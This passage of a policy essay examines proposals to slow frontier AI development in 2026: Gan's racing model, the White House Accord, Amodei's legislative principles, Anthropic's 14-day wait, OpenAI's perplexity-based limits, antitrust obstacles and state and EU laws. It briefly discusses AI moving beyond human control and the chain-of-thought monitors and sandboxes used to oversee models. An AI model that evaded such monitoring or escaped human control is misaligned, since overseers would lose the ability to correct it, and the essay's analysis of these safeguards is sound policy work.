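The model is also limited to two firms that agree about the hazard and can't speed up safety by spending more on it. It shows that restraint can be possible despite rivalry. But one optimistic company could still keep everyone racing, as in the earlier example of a rival that puts the chance of doom at 5%.

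### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much rivalry speeds up development. Gan considers three laboratories in a takeoff period, which starts when a model automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule setting the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1%.

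Gan gives two reasons why three competing laboratories would race. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize. Each laboratory also bears only a third of the danger that its own research adds, because a catastrophe would destroy the other two laboratories' stakes as well.

Gan infers the strength of the prize by elimination. At the assumed racing speed, another month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Each month of delay costs a laboratory 0.25% because money is worth less the later it comes. A laboratory that counted only a third of the danger would therefore accept another month if it cut the hazard by at least three times that, or 0.75 points. The laboratories in the scenario refuse a delay that offers 8.3 points. Discounting and the uncounted danger explain only part of this reluctance, and Gan attributes the rest to the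 prize.

Removing the prize alone would eliminate more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, it would eliminate 69%. These shares depend on removing the prize before correcting the other cause, which is that laboratories ignore part of the danger. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize, so some of the effect comes from the two causes combined. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one.

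These percentages come largely from Gan's assumptions and do not measure the real industry. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing into capability research, then makes the prize strong enough to explain that share. But companies might be hurrying mainly because they think the danger is much smaller. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no prize, however strong, can explain the assumed speed, and the low end of Amodei's 10–25% range is below that level. The prize still plausibly matters more than the shared danger.

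The common rule is also far stricter than it might seem from the 69-month figure. In the same scenario, halving the share of computing used for capability research delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower laboratory has more of it at each stage. By Gan's formula, delaying the end to 69 months requires cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%, though by then 0.06% would be more than three times as much computing as the original 50%. No head of a frontier company has proposed anything close to this.

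If only one laboratory adopts the coordinated research share, it achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan finds that perfect openness would slow everyone to the coordinated pace. If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created. In practice, openness is imperfect because companies publish late and keep some work private. Published discoveries also reach foreign competitors.

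### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because every laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as it does without them. Audits could reduce the danger if they made companies work harder on safety. But in his main scenario, even forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25% would cut the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

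Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from his setup, in which only a change in the reward for speed can change the speed. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could also help sustain a slowdown that the companies already preferred, if auditors could tell competitors that a company had not secretly trained a more capable model. But the Accord's audits are about safety, and a company could pass them while moving as fast as it liked.

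### What companies and their staff propose

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, but did not ask companies to slow down straight away. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by September. Asking for these tools makes sense if a company's main worry is that it can't see what its competitors are doing. The letter left open who would set a limit and who would enforce it.

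Amodei's essay of September 12 proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Unlike bank supervisors, who have a regulator's authority, Anthropic's evaluators work there at the company's invitation.

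In his essay of November 30, Amodei turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details of his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
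- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. The agency could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet safety and security standards for that level, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it did not.

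The rules would apply to any company with models at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law.

These proposals go well beyond the Accord because they would let an outsider stop a company. They would also apply before release, when recursive self-improvement would happen. But thezvi doubts that the risk reports and audits would have enough force. He does not see how to write a reporting requirement that would prevent a determined company from complying only on paper, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

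Anthropic's own version is much weaker than the law its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants. The company will wait 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said Anthropic's period could grow over time. Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

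Häggström supposes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days under Anthropic's rule total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law total 360 to 540. The real delay would be shorter, since the company can keep working with its older models while it waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by half its length, for a total of six weeks under Anthropic's rule and six to nine months under the law. Unless the agency extended the waits, even the law would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

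The 14-day wait should be judged as only one part of Amodei's plan. A company that adopted the 90-day wait alone would give its competitors most of the advantage, which is why he wants a law. The shorter wait tests whether the rule is workable and shows how much delay a leading company thinks it can accept without a law.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. Amodei's speed limits would give safety work time to catch up, whereas OpenAI's limit on intelligence could remain even after alignment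 succeeded. OpenAI would relax that limit as people's abilities grew and their confidence in safety methods improved.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and powerful abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know which.

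If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.7 means about 50%. Companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

An agreed perplexity score is easier to check than a general promise to be careful. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different texts, so they would need a shared test and would have to keep it out of their training data. A more basic problem is that perplexity mainly tracks pre-training, so a company could stay at the agreed score and still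 make its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning or better tools. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements.

The proposal has no enforcer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's text does not answer these questions either. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

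| Proposal or agreement | What it would limit | Who would check | Who could stop a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing directly; it asks for tools to make pacing possible | Undecided | Undecided |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Departures from a company's own safety commitments | Outside evaluators | The company |
| White House Accord, September | Poor safety controls, but not speed | Auditors | Nobody |
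| Amodei's proposed law, November | Dangerous models and fast self-improvement | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators | A government authority |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Its own use of new models in capability research | Anthropic and any evaluators it admits | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Intelligence and capability beyond agreed thresholds | Undecided | Undecided |

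### Collusion with good intentions

Competition law makes it hard for companies to agree on a slowdown by themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers would get worse products than they would have if the companies had kept competing. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

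A good motive may not make an agreement to slow down legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' society defended the rule by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument.

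Regulators have also taken action against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. These cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back technology that might endanger it. A court might accept that distinction, but companies can't be sure that it would before they sign an agreement.

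The law allows competitors some room to coordinate. They can usually agree on technical safety standards that aren't a cover for restricting competition, and they may lobby together for a law that slows them all. A company may also slow down by itself and watch whether others follow, because US law generally doesn't treat parallel conduct as collusion without an agreement. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* sustain pacing this way. But a chief executive who publicly promises to slow down if competitors do the same comes close to proposing an agreement.

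Governments can remove the antitrust problem. Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could impose the limit itself, so that the companies would not need to agree with each other. Supervising the companies matters as much as exempting them, because companies allowed to coordinate on pace might also use their meetings to discuss prices or keep out newcomers.

### Laws that already bind competitors

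The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common rule. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies with the most powerful models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

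The EU AI Act changes the incentive somewhat, because a company can't gain an advantage in Europe by skipping the required work when its competitors face the same rule. Regulators' power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the fine, which a company might be willing to pay to win the race. But the Act does not limit the pace of progress, and it may not cover a model that an American company only uses internally.

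New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also treats large competitors alike, but it mainly requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and, for later ones, $3 million, which Anthropic earns in about 23 minutes.

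Disclosure can still help by giving customers and courts information to act on and by making broken promises easier to notice. But a company can comply with a disclosure law by honestly reporting a dangerous plan, and then carry it out.

Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Its effect on the race depends on whether it lets anybody hold back a model. Reports and audits raise costs for every company, but they don't change the reward for being first.

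Lotz notes that the states have led on AI regulation, and that policymakers in Washington are arguing over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". That is safer if the federal rules are weak, but a single strong federal rule would do more to pace development, because frontier companies compete nationally and one state has little power over training done elsewhere.

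### Opposition and other countries

A binding slowdown in the United States would need political support that it currently lacks. President Trump opposes slowing down, and the Accord does not address speed, which fits his position. Jensen Huang also opposes a slowdown, which might leave some of Nvidia's chips unsold. Nvidia signed the Accord, but its support for safety audits evidently does not extend to limits on speed.

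The hardest objection to a slowdown is that other countries may continue developing AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger as long as the leader does not advance, because the danger depends only on the most capable model. If foreign competitors are about four months behind, as the best downloadable models are, a two-month pause in the United States would let them narrow the gap but not take the lead. A year-long pause would require their cooperation or some other way of slowing them.

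Amodei wants to maintain the American lead by restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it on safety. These aims could conflict, since China may be less willing to cooperate with a country trying to hold it back. But a country that had already fallen behind might prefer a joint limit to an unlimited race. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the objection is therefore weaker.

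The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It may prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but neither side can use it to check what the other is training. Verification is also harder between governments than between companies. An American evaluator can work inside Anthropic under contract, but China is unlikely to give American evaluators the same access to its laboratories, and the United States may be no more willing to admit Chinese evaluators.

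### Using the time

Some critics object that even a successful slowdown would leave the danger in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar believes people must not build AI too powerful for humans to control, however slowly they do it.

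The economic models do not answer this objection, because they assume that safety improves with time. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows steadily. After 18 months it has removed about 79% of the danger that a given model would otherwise pose, and after 69 months about 99.7%. So the low risk under the common rule comes largely from assuming that six years of safety research would nearly solve the problem. Gan based this rate of learning on a target from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the target is a judgement, not an observation. He also points out that if safety research achieved nothing, slower development could increase the total risk, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models.

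Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold likewise advances on its own. If it stopped, firms could keep level with safety only by halting capability growth altogether. They would accept giving up all their growth only if the hazard were much larger. Self-interested companies would therefore be least willing to hold back if, as MIRI thinks, alignment research is making little real progress.

There is some evidence that extra time would help. Anthropic's automated researchers made progress on known failures within days, and the companies have used their pauses to repair monitors and sandboxes. This supports slowing down before models become much more dangerous, but it cannot show that two more years would be enough to align a superintelligence.

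A fixed waiting period ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Amodei's fifth principle is stronger in this respect, because a company could not proceed until its model met the required standard. If nobody could meet that standard for a superintelligence, the slowdown would become a ban, as long as the authority setting the standard kept it in place while companies and other governments pressed for permission to continue.
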